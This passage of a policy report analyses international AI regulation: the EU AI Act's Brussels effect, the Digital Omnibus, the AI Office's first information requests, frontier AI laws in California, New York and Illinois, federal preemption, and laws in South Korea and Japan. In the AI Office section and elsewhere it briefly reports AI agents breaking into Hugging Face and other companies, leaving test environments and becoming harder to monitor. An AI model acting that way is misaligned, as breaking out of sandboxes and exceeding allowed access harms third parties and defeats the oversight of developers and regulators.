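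Bradford calls a target inelastic if it cannot escape a rule by moving. The AI Act does well on this criterion because a company that sells in Europe keeps its duties even if it moves a training run to Texas.

Non-divisibility is the hardest condition to judge, because a frontier model is divisible in some respects and not in others. Changing what a model learns requires another training run, which costs tens of millions or more, so a developer has good reason to train once and give customers everywhere the same changes. Guarding the weights is also non-divisible, since a thief needs only one copy. Other measures are easy to confine to Europe. A company can filter only the answers that European customers see, or report incidents only to the AI Office.

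Suppose a developer would earn 100 a year in Europe and 400 elsewhere, and a separate European version costs 15 to maintain. If a safeguard lowers earnings by 3 percent, using it outside Europe costs the developer 12, so the developer applies it worldwide. If the safeguard lowers earnings by 5 percent, that cost rises to 20, and the developer makes two versions. The cutoff is 15/400, or 3.75 percent. The Brussels effect is therefore strongest for safeguards that customers hardly notice.

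A developer can more easily give regions different release dates than different models. If it needs three months to finish the tests that the EU requires, it can delay the release everywhere or only in the EU.

| Choice | Loss in Europe | Loss elsewhere | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait three months everywhere | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Release in Europe three months later | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Leave Europe | 100 | 0 | 100 |

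The developer releases the model in Europe later, and Americans use it for three months before the tests are complete. They still benefit from any repair, but it comes too late to prevent harm done in the meantime. A late launch also creates a problem that did not arise with phone chargers. The EU goes without the product but is still exposed to some of the danger, since the model can attack European networks from abroad.

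Companies have delayed AI products in Europe before, though the best-known cases were not about the AI Act's safety duties. In 2024 Apple held back a set of AI features, blaming the EU's competition law for digital platforms, and released them there the following year. Meta also held back a model in 2024 that could handle images as well as text, amid a dispute over the use of personal data in training. These delays show that it is practical for companies to release products later in the EU than elsewhere. It is unclear whether developers now do so because of the systemic-risk duties, and the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

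### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

When the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Bradford's conditions to forecast how far it would spread beyond the EU. They replaced the condition that targets cannot move with the question of whether customers would keep buying if compliance made a product more expensive or less useful. They also replaced the yes-or-no question of divisibility with the cost of "early forking", which means changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two versions.

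They also described four routes to the de jure effect, in which other states copy the law. A government may think the EU's rule is a good model. It may accept similar rules in international negotiations. Its companies may already comply with the EU's rule, so a similar law would cost them little. Or the EU may offer it an incentive, for example through trade terms.

| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
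| --- | --- |
| Companies will apply some rules for high-risk uses worldwide, particularly large American ones | Untested, because these rules have not started |
| Makers of foundation models (the older name for general-purpose models) may adapt them to EU rules, and legislators may add duties for them | Legislators added the duties, but the worldwide effect is uncertain |
| Some other states will adopt laws inspired by the EU's | Plausible, as laws in American states and South Korea have similar elements |
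| China is likelier than the United States to copy the EU | Doubtful for frontier models, since several American states have passed laws that resemble the Code |
| The United States will not legislate more strictly than the EU | Correct for the federal government, whose June 2026 order was voluntary |

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about high-risk uses, which they expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. Medical devices and some systems for managing workers were among the cases they thought most likely. It is too early to judge that forecast. They were more tentative about foundation models, but the law has gone further on these than the proposal they were reading. They saw that possibility before ChatGPT appeared.

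The forecasters were less accurate in expecting the EU to have high regulatory capacity. The EU postponed the rules they thought would spread, officially because standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

### Comply, evade or leave

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect neither a Brussels effect nor worldwide harmonisation in the short to medium term. They treat regulation as a contest in which companies may evade a rule and governments may let them.

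1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. Companies comply or evade.
3. If they evade, the government enforces the rule or tolerates the evasion.

Companies can also withdraw from the market. The possible results are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

An example with invented numbers shows how the last step determines the earlier ones. Suppose compliance costs a developer 20, and leaving Europe costs it 100. Evasion costs it 5 if the Commission does nothing and 60 if the Commission enforces. Enforcement is worth 30 to the Commission and costs it 10 in staff and court cases, plus the cost of any retaliation by another government. If retaliation would cost 5, the Commission gains by enforcing. The developer foresees this and complies at once, so no case reaches court. If retaliation would cost 25, the Commission would lose by enforcing the same law, so the developer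 evades.

When many jurisdictions regulate AI, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes: separate national regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonisation, one powerful jurisdiction setting the rule for all, and fragmentation into markets so different that companies must build separate products or abandon some markets. They think the world is moving towards fragmentation, because governments see AI as a matter of security, sovereignty and industrial policy and will accept higher costs to keep control of it. An American government that tries to attract AI companies with light rules also makes strict rules more costly elsewhere. Companies also lobby for regulation that suits them, and Lancieri and colleagues say Mistral, a French developer, has partly succeeded in the EU. They accept that groups of like-minded countries may still agree on common rules where they benefit from doing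 so.

Lancieri and colleagues' argument fits some rules better than others. Rules on training data or where computers must be located can easily diverge, because they concern who controls the industry. A developer can much more easily satisfy several governments that each want to know whether a model can help make a weapon, since it can show them all the same test results. A developer might therefore face a fragmented market for data but much the same safety tests everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues wrote about AI regulation in general, though, and their evidence, including Apple's and Meta's delayed products, has little bearing on those tests.

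### The signatories and the pressure from Washington

Most leading Western developers signed the Code. The first list, in August 2025, had more than two dozen names, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and the large Chinese developers were absent. (The list of over 180 organisations that the Commission released in August 2026 belongs to another code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

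Meta refused to sign the Code but is still bound by Article 55, so it has to prove compliance another way. This may put it at a disadvantage, because the Commission has to assess a non-signatory's methods one by one and has no commitments under the Code to count in the company's favour if it sets a fine. xAI accepted the Code's safety and security chapter, which protects other countries, but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright.

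Pressure from the United States began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought unfair to American technology companies. His main targets were digital taxes and laws on online platforms, but a tariff threat makes it riskier to enforce any law against an American company, including the AI Act.

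Some of the pressure came from European companies. In July 2025, Airbus, Mistral and other large companies asked the Commission to pause the main parts of the Act for two years, including the duties for general-purpose models.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The companies got part of what they wanted. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules for high-risk uses were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* lists the original dates.

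| Rules | Original start | New start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
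| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The postponed rules cover how developers and users of high-risk systems must manage risk, keep records and provide human oversight. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The Omnibus also weakened, but did not delay, companies' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Companies now need only take measures to support their staff's learning.

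In other places it made the Act stricter. It added the ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. In those cases officials can enter premises in the EU and copy records, and daily penalties can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover.

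The frontier duties remained in place despite the American threats and the European request for a pause. This may be because they place little burden on European companies, few of which train models above the threshold. Rules on recruitment software, by contrast, affect users in every member state.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information, probably on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is likelier because Mätzler's firm represents developers that deal with the AI Office, and 29 August was a Saturday.

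One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data.

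It is unclear how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler reports their title as "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a "simple" request under the Omnibus's separate rules for AI systems. But the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models for not complying with a request, so developers would be unwise to treat answering as optional.

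OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there were further reports of agents leaving their test environments. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should get their houses in order and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

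By late November the Commission was still collecting information. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to a report that Uuk summarises. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter urged it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market.

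Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the Commission may be right to start with careful questions. But it has not yet reached the step in Lancieri and colleagues' game where a government shows whether it will enforce its rules or tolerate violations. Developers that answered its letters have learned little about what it would do if one of them refused to change a model.

### Has Europe shifted the burden?

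In 2026 the EU postponed rules that mainly protect Europeans from European uses of AI, such as unfair recruitment software, but kept duties that make models safer for everyone. A leader trying to free-ride, as in Varian's model, would have done nearly the opposite, first giving up the measures that mainly benefit others and keeping those that benefit itself.

That was less generous than it sounds, because American developers pay for most of the testing that the EU requires, whereas a contributor in Varian's model pays for its own contribution. The EU funds the AI Office, and Europe also receives some products late and risks American retaliation. A jurisdiction that can make foreign companies pay for prevention has much less reason to leave it to others, and that explains the EU's conduct better than any special concern for the rest of the world. It also suggests that any shortfall will be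 in the work the EU has to fund itself, and the EU has in fact economised on checking.

The evidence better supports the idea that the EU is a leader that wants others to match it. The EU is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, it renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. A jurisdiction trying to free-ride would have little use for such a pact. So far the EU has failed to persuade President Trump, and similar laws elsewhere may owe as much to the companies' own frameworks and shared alarm about new models as to EU influence.

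Evidence up to December 2026 suggests that the EU is a leader with partial and uncertain followers. The clearest test of its leadership would be an EU order to change a model already on sale. If the developer changed the model for all its customers, the order would increase prevention far beyond the EU's borders. If the developer instead withdrew the model from Europe and kept selling it elsewhere, Europeans would lose access to it but still face most of the risk.

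## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states passed laws on frontier AI within ten months. California's governor signed the first in September 2025, New York's governor signed the second that December, and Illinois's governor signed the third in July 2026. All three laws apply to the same handful of companies, so their requirements are easy to compare.

The comparison is more useful for understanding how jurisdictions copy each other's laws than how rivals behave. American states share a language, a legal tradition and a national market, and these three also have Democratic governors. None of them fears that another will use AI against it in a war, and Congress can override them all. If even these states had passed incompatible laws, countries would seem unlikely to converge, but the states' agreement is much weaker evidence that countries will agree.

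Most other states have no comparable law. They may be free-riding, since a Texan can read the safety plan that a company publishes to satisfy California. Or their legislators may dislike regulation, and the lack of a law is consistent with either explanation.

### The three laws

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for their models, and would have made their liability for harm clearer. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls SB 53 a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois's is SB 315.

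| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, hire an outside auditor every year |
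| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and the audit |

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. By the usual approximation, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the EU threshold at about 110 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion.

The laws concern catastrophic risk. California's law covers incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause more than $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters.

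The penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same maximum for each violation in New York, though other summaries put it at $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, a $3 million fine is 0.01 percent of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine is 300 times as much.

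### What New York copied and what Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill as passed would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

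The revenue threshold is much better evidence that New York copied California than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which New York's bill already had and a federal executive order had used in 2023. New York's bill originally set its second threshold at more than $100 million in computing costs to train a model. The amended law replaced this with California's test, which is whether the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen that test separately, and the negotiations leave little doubt that New York took it from California.

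New York's law became weaker than the original bill because it copied California's. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the final version as "narrower and less punitive". New York dropped its ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models when it adopted the approach of California's SB 53, which has no such ban. It kept a few stricter provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, and gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to make further rules.

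A first law can therefore weaken a later one, as California's may have done in New York. But if California had not supplied an alternative, Hochul might have vetoed the original bill, just as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and left New York with no frontier AI law.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the California and New York laws "in significant part", according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but it is the only state law that also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. The audit requirement starts two years after California's SB 53 took effect.

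When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Governor Newsom has also blamed federal inaction and described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

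If the states acted for the reasons they gave, state and federal rules are strategic substitutes, because the states did more when Washington did less. The state laws look more like complements to one another, because California's law made New York's and Illinois's easier to pass.

### Why the laws look alike

The states regulate the same few companies. A developer that has already written a safety framework for California can send it to New York with little extra work, so it has less reason to fight the second law than the first. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, though it said it would prefer a federal rule.

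As with the EU's rules, moving away would not help a developer much, because the RAISE Act covers models that developers build, deploy or operate in New York, wherever the company has its offices. Refusing to serve California, New York and Illinois would also be costly, since Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

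Fear of federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, may also have encouraged states to copy each other. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, objecting to "50 discordant" state standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That objection is weaker when states have nearly the same law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The dates fit this explanation, but a governor who only wanted a milder bill would have done the same.

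Technology companies argue that state laws are a burdensome patchwork. Their trade association, the CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

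The argument is strongest where laws conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA: online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they may keep to do it. Even a careful company would find it hard to obey both requirements. Schruers also said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

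Neither point applies well to the three frontier laws. Most of their duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and where the laws differ, a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national compliance standard in practice. A developer must still deal with several regulators, who may interpret similar words differently, and another state could depart from the common text.

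### Federal attempts to override state law

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | A 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump's order creates a task force to sue states and threatens some of their broadband funding | In force, but the order cannot itself repeal a state law |
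| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development | Congress has not done so |
| June 2026 | A draft bill in the House would freeze such state laws for three years | Its sponsors followed it with the narrower FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that existing federal law already displaces some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
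| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |

The June 2026 draft, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have imposed federal duties on the industry in exchange for removing states' power to regulate how companies build models. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that it would have required audits every six months, twice as often as in Illinois, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The limit on states and the main federal duties would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed a frontier law there, objected to a three-year ban on state action because "three years is a lifetime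 in AI".

After the Democrats won the November 2026 elections, Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws into "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

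A deadlock now seems likely. Democrats will be able to block a broad federal override of state laws, but they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to pass a strict federal law over Trump's veto. On a panel in December, Fiefia and Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. If they are right, the state laws will stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

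Federal pressure can change a state law before any court rules. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions such as hiring, a different subject from frontier AI. After xAI and the federal Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a version based on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Companies had opposed the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

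### Legislating before an override

The expectation that Congress will override a state's law can discourage the state from acting or give it a reason to hurry. Suppose a law costs a state 6 to prepare and defend, and protects its residents from harm worth 4 a year. Over five years the law prevents harm worth 20, so the state passes it. If Congress will override the law after one year, it prevents harm worth only 4, which is less than it costs, so the state doesn't pass it.

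But Congress may borrow from state laws when it writes its own. Suppose a strong national law would be worth 15 to the state, and passing the state law first makes a strong national law 20 percentage points more likely. That adds 3 to the state law's expected value, bringing the total to 7, so the state passes the law after all.

The June 2026 draft of the federal bill resembles California's SB 53 in three ways, which is good evidence of borrowing. It applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, required them to publish a "frontier AI framework", and defined a catastrophe by 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. California had therefore influenced the federal bill, even though the bill would have taken away some of the state's power to legislate.

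States also gain by acting early because existing laws are harder to displace, which gives opponents of state regulation a reason to hurry too. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) quotes Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, as saying of state AI laws that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption".

The kind of federal override matters as much as its date. A ceiling forbids states to go beyond the federal rule, so a strict state would lose what it has gained. A floor leaves that state's law in place and raises the others to the federal minimum, so it would bind the states that may have been free-riding. But a floor can be hard to apply. If a state law required faster incident reports than the federal law but no audits, somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective.

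Governors may also want to go first for reasons that none of these sums include. Newsom will probably run for president in 2028. He can take credit for the country's first frontier AI law even if Congress later overrides it.

### Whether the laws require prevention

So far, the three states have converged mainly on requiring disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 also requires large developers to implement their plans for managing catastrophic risk. But each developer writes its own plan. None of the laws sets a minimum amount of testing or requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

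A developer can comply with the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois and still test a model for less time than is efficient. Suppose it would choose to test for one week when three weeks would be efficient. California requires it to publish its one-week plan and carry it out, and New York requires much the same. From 2028, Illinois will also require an auditor to check that the developer did what it promised.

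Disclosure could indirectly lead developers to test for longer. Customers and insurers may compare plans and avoid the developer with the weakest one. A developer that has published a plan also cannot quietly abandon it under pressure to release a model, and legislators can learn from the plans what to require later. But companies may commit to less in their plans if they must do everything the plans say.

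A second disclosure law adds little information, because the public needs to see a plan only once. The later laws are still useful as a backup if a court strikes down California's, and they let more officials punish a developer that breaks its commitments.

Even as a disclosure law, SB 53 leaves out a good deal. According to CalMatters, developers have to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. That excludes many of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which did other kinds of damage. It also excludes near misses, which a regulator needs to know about to prevent the next incident.

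### California's next step

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 2029 nobody may carry out audits under California's AI laws without registering. It also sets rules on independence, such as barring auditors from checking their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of state-approved auditor, the independent verification organisation.

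Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. SB 813 does give developers an incentive to hire one, because a court can consider the audit if someone sues the company over harm from its model, though the audit does not decide the case.

California therefore regulates auditors but, unlike Illinois, does not require audits. The two approaches could complement each other. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which orders officials to publish the criteria for approved auditors by 1 May 2027 and to open the registry by 1 December 2027. The registry is due a month before the Illinois audits begin, so Illinois developers could choose auditors from it. SB 813 also directs officials to accept work that auditors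 have done for similar requirements elsewhere, which should spare developers some duplication.

The same order asked for proposals to strengthen the law, and the administration published them in November. They would require much more prevention than any of the three laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit how far companies use AI to design more powerful AI. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

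None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare. But Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) that legislators would probably not take up AI regulation before Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom on 4 January 2027. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and shutdown powers.

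He has also acknowledged that California's AI rules are not the strongest in the country and said that this "begins to change in January" (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). A wish to overtake Illinois may therefore be one motive. But the September order cites people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons and AI agents that hacked companies, and it does not mention Illinois. As with Australia's plan, alarm at recent events explains the timing better than another jurisdiction's law does.

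California could do more than most first movers because many of the leading developers are based there. Its officials could inspect a model during training, whereas Australia's would need American consent. But California also has more to lose if the companies leave. Wiblin, who supports the plan, argues that they could not move their researchers within a few months, but they could over several years. The state could then still regulate models sold in California, but it could no longer inspect them during training.

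## Regulating later: the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

New York benefited from coming second because its legislators could reuse California's text and developers had already prepared for similar duties. A country that waits longer can also see what the first law costs companies, whether officials learn anything from it, and which provisions quickly become outdated. It may also attract developers who dislike the first law.

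While a country has no law, observers can't easily tell whether it is learning from a leader or free riding on the leader's prevention. A country that waits to learn eventually passes a rule, probably a better one than it would have written at the start, whereas a free rider passes a weaker rule or none because the leader's rule already protects it.

### When waiting pays for each state but costs both

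Suppose states A and B can each pass a testing rule now or in a year. A rule passed now averts damage of 5 in each state during the first year. A rule passed at either time averts damage of 20 in each state after the first year. Acting now costs a state 10, partly because it will make mistakes, while acting later on good evidence costs 4. The table gives the damage averted minus the cost, under two assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

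| | Evidence arrives anyway | Evidence comes only from an earlier rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both act now | 40 each | 40 each |
| A acts now, B waits | A 35, B 41 | A 35, B 41 |
| Both wait | 36 each | 30 each |

If evidence arrives anyway, perhaps from incidents or companies' own tests, each state does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Acting now costs it 6 more than waiting and averts only 5 in harm at home. It would also avert 5 in harm abroad, but the state ignores that. So both wait, neither is protected in the first year, and each ends up with 36 instead of the 40 it would have if both acted now.

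If the evidence can come only from an earlier rule, two states that both wait learn nothing. A then gets 41 if it follows B, 35 if it goes first and 30 if both wait. Each state may therefore wait in the hope that the other will go first.

B isn't free riding in either case, because it still passes its rule in the second year, paying 4 to avert 20 in harm at home. But if A's tests already caught nearly every fault, B's rule would avert only 3 more, less than the 4 it costs, so B would never pass it.

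### Harm that nobody can undo

Economists have studied a different kind of waiting, in which society delays using the technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose sectors can each adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may prove dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and some sectors may be unable to return to the old technology. In the model, it is best to adopt the new technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

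A simplified example shows how that can happen. Adopting a technology a year early earns a country 10. There is a 10 percent chance that the technology is harmful, which the country would discover by waiting a year. If it has already adopted the technology, it cannot give it up, and the harm starts at 5 a year and grows at the same rate g as the technology. With a discount rate of 8 percent, that harm is worth

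5/(0.08 − g).

If g is 2 percent, the harm is worth about 83 and the expected loss is 8.3, so the country adopts at once. If g is 4 percent, the harm is worth 125 and the expected loss is 12.5, so it waits.

Companies that do not bear all the damage a technology causes will adopt it too quickly. If a government postpones its law, those companies set the pace, so the case for waiting to use a technology is often a case for regulating it early. A minister who wants to delay legislation therefore needs a reason other than uncertainty.

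One such argument, from Gans (2024), is that if people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption also delays the discovery. Faster adoption may then be better, especially if society can still reverse it. This seems right for a fault such as bias in recruitment software, which may appear only when employers use the product. It is less convincing for AI agents that break into other people's computers, because much of the alarming evidence of 2026 came from training runs and tests, before customers had the models.

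### Why a follower may have little to copy

Learning from a leader also requires the leader to try something that suits the follower. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, study districts that choose whether to experiment and which policy to try. Each district would rather copy than experiment. Their main finding is that districts choose policies that are too dissimilar, in order to discourage others from copying, and so learn less from each other than they could.

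A state can gain by deliberately making its rule less useful to another state, because the other state may then run its own trial. Suppose states A and B can each run a trial that costs 10 and succeeds half the time. A successful rule is worth 30 to the state it was designed for, but only 22 to the other, whose circumstances differ. If A runs a trial, B expects 11 from waiting to copy it and 10.5 from also running its own, so B waits. If A alters its rule so that it is worth 27 to A and 19 to B, B expects 9.5 from waiting and 9.75 from its own trial, so B runs one. If A's trial fails, A can now copy B's rule if B's succeeds, so A's expected gain rises from 5 to 9.

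Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that harmonises policies only after the districts have experimented. Callander described it to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) as a "clumsy central government" that can nudge the states in one direction but not dictate much. Congress could do this for American states, but no world body could do it for countries. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, also doubt the popular idea that independent states are good laboratories. In their voting model, decentralised government leads to too little experimentation.

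AI legislators show no sign of discouraging others from copying their laws. California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and the EU promotes common rules abroad. One reason is probably that a follower that adopts a pre-emptive AI rule also protects the leader, whereas followers in Callander and Harstad's model give the leader only information. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle to learning, because the Commission keeps developers' test results confidential.

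### South Korea: European categories and an American number

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, only four months after the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies.

The strictest safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold the Act left the government to set by decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Separate duties cover "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, recruitment and lending. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

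Much of the Korean law resembles the EU's AI Act, including its special rules for sensitive uses, its extra duties for very large models and its application to foreign companies. Korea may not have copied these features, because its legislators had been proposing AI bills since 2020, before the European Commission published its own proposal. The threshold is better evidence of influence, because it matches the one in California's law and the 2023 American executive order rather than the one in the EU's AI Act. It probably also exempts most Korean developers, whose models have been smaller than the largest American ones.

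South Korea left out the EU's list of banned uses and set far smaller penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer that neglects the high-compute duties risks a fine only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, until late January 2027 or later, before imposing any fines.

South Korea has partly converged with the earlier rules. Its law requires developers to assess and reduce risk, but the fine is too small to matter to a leading American company. The law's influence depends more on whether such a company would defy the government of a country where it wants customers.

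### Japan: a law with almost no duties

Japan also has an AI law, the AI Promotion Act. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy and tells companies to cooperate with that policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the Act contains no fines, sets no computing threshold and requires no tests before a model's release.

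The government's reasons were mostly domestic. It thought Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and that many people were uneasy about it. It wanted to encourage use while relying on existing laws, such as privacy, copyright and criminal law, to deal with misuse. It preferred guidelines because AI changes quickly, and wanted new rules only where voluntary measures proved insufficient.

Japan considered stricter rules before passing its light law in 2025. In early 2024, a group in the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed binding duties for developers of the most powerful models. Japan had also led work in the G7 on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process, which fits its preference for guidance.

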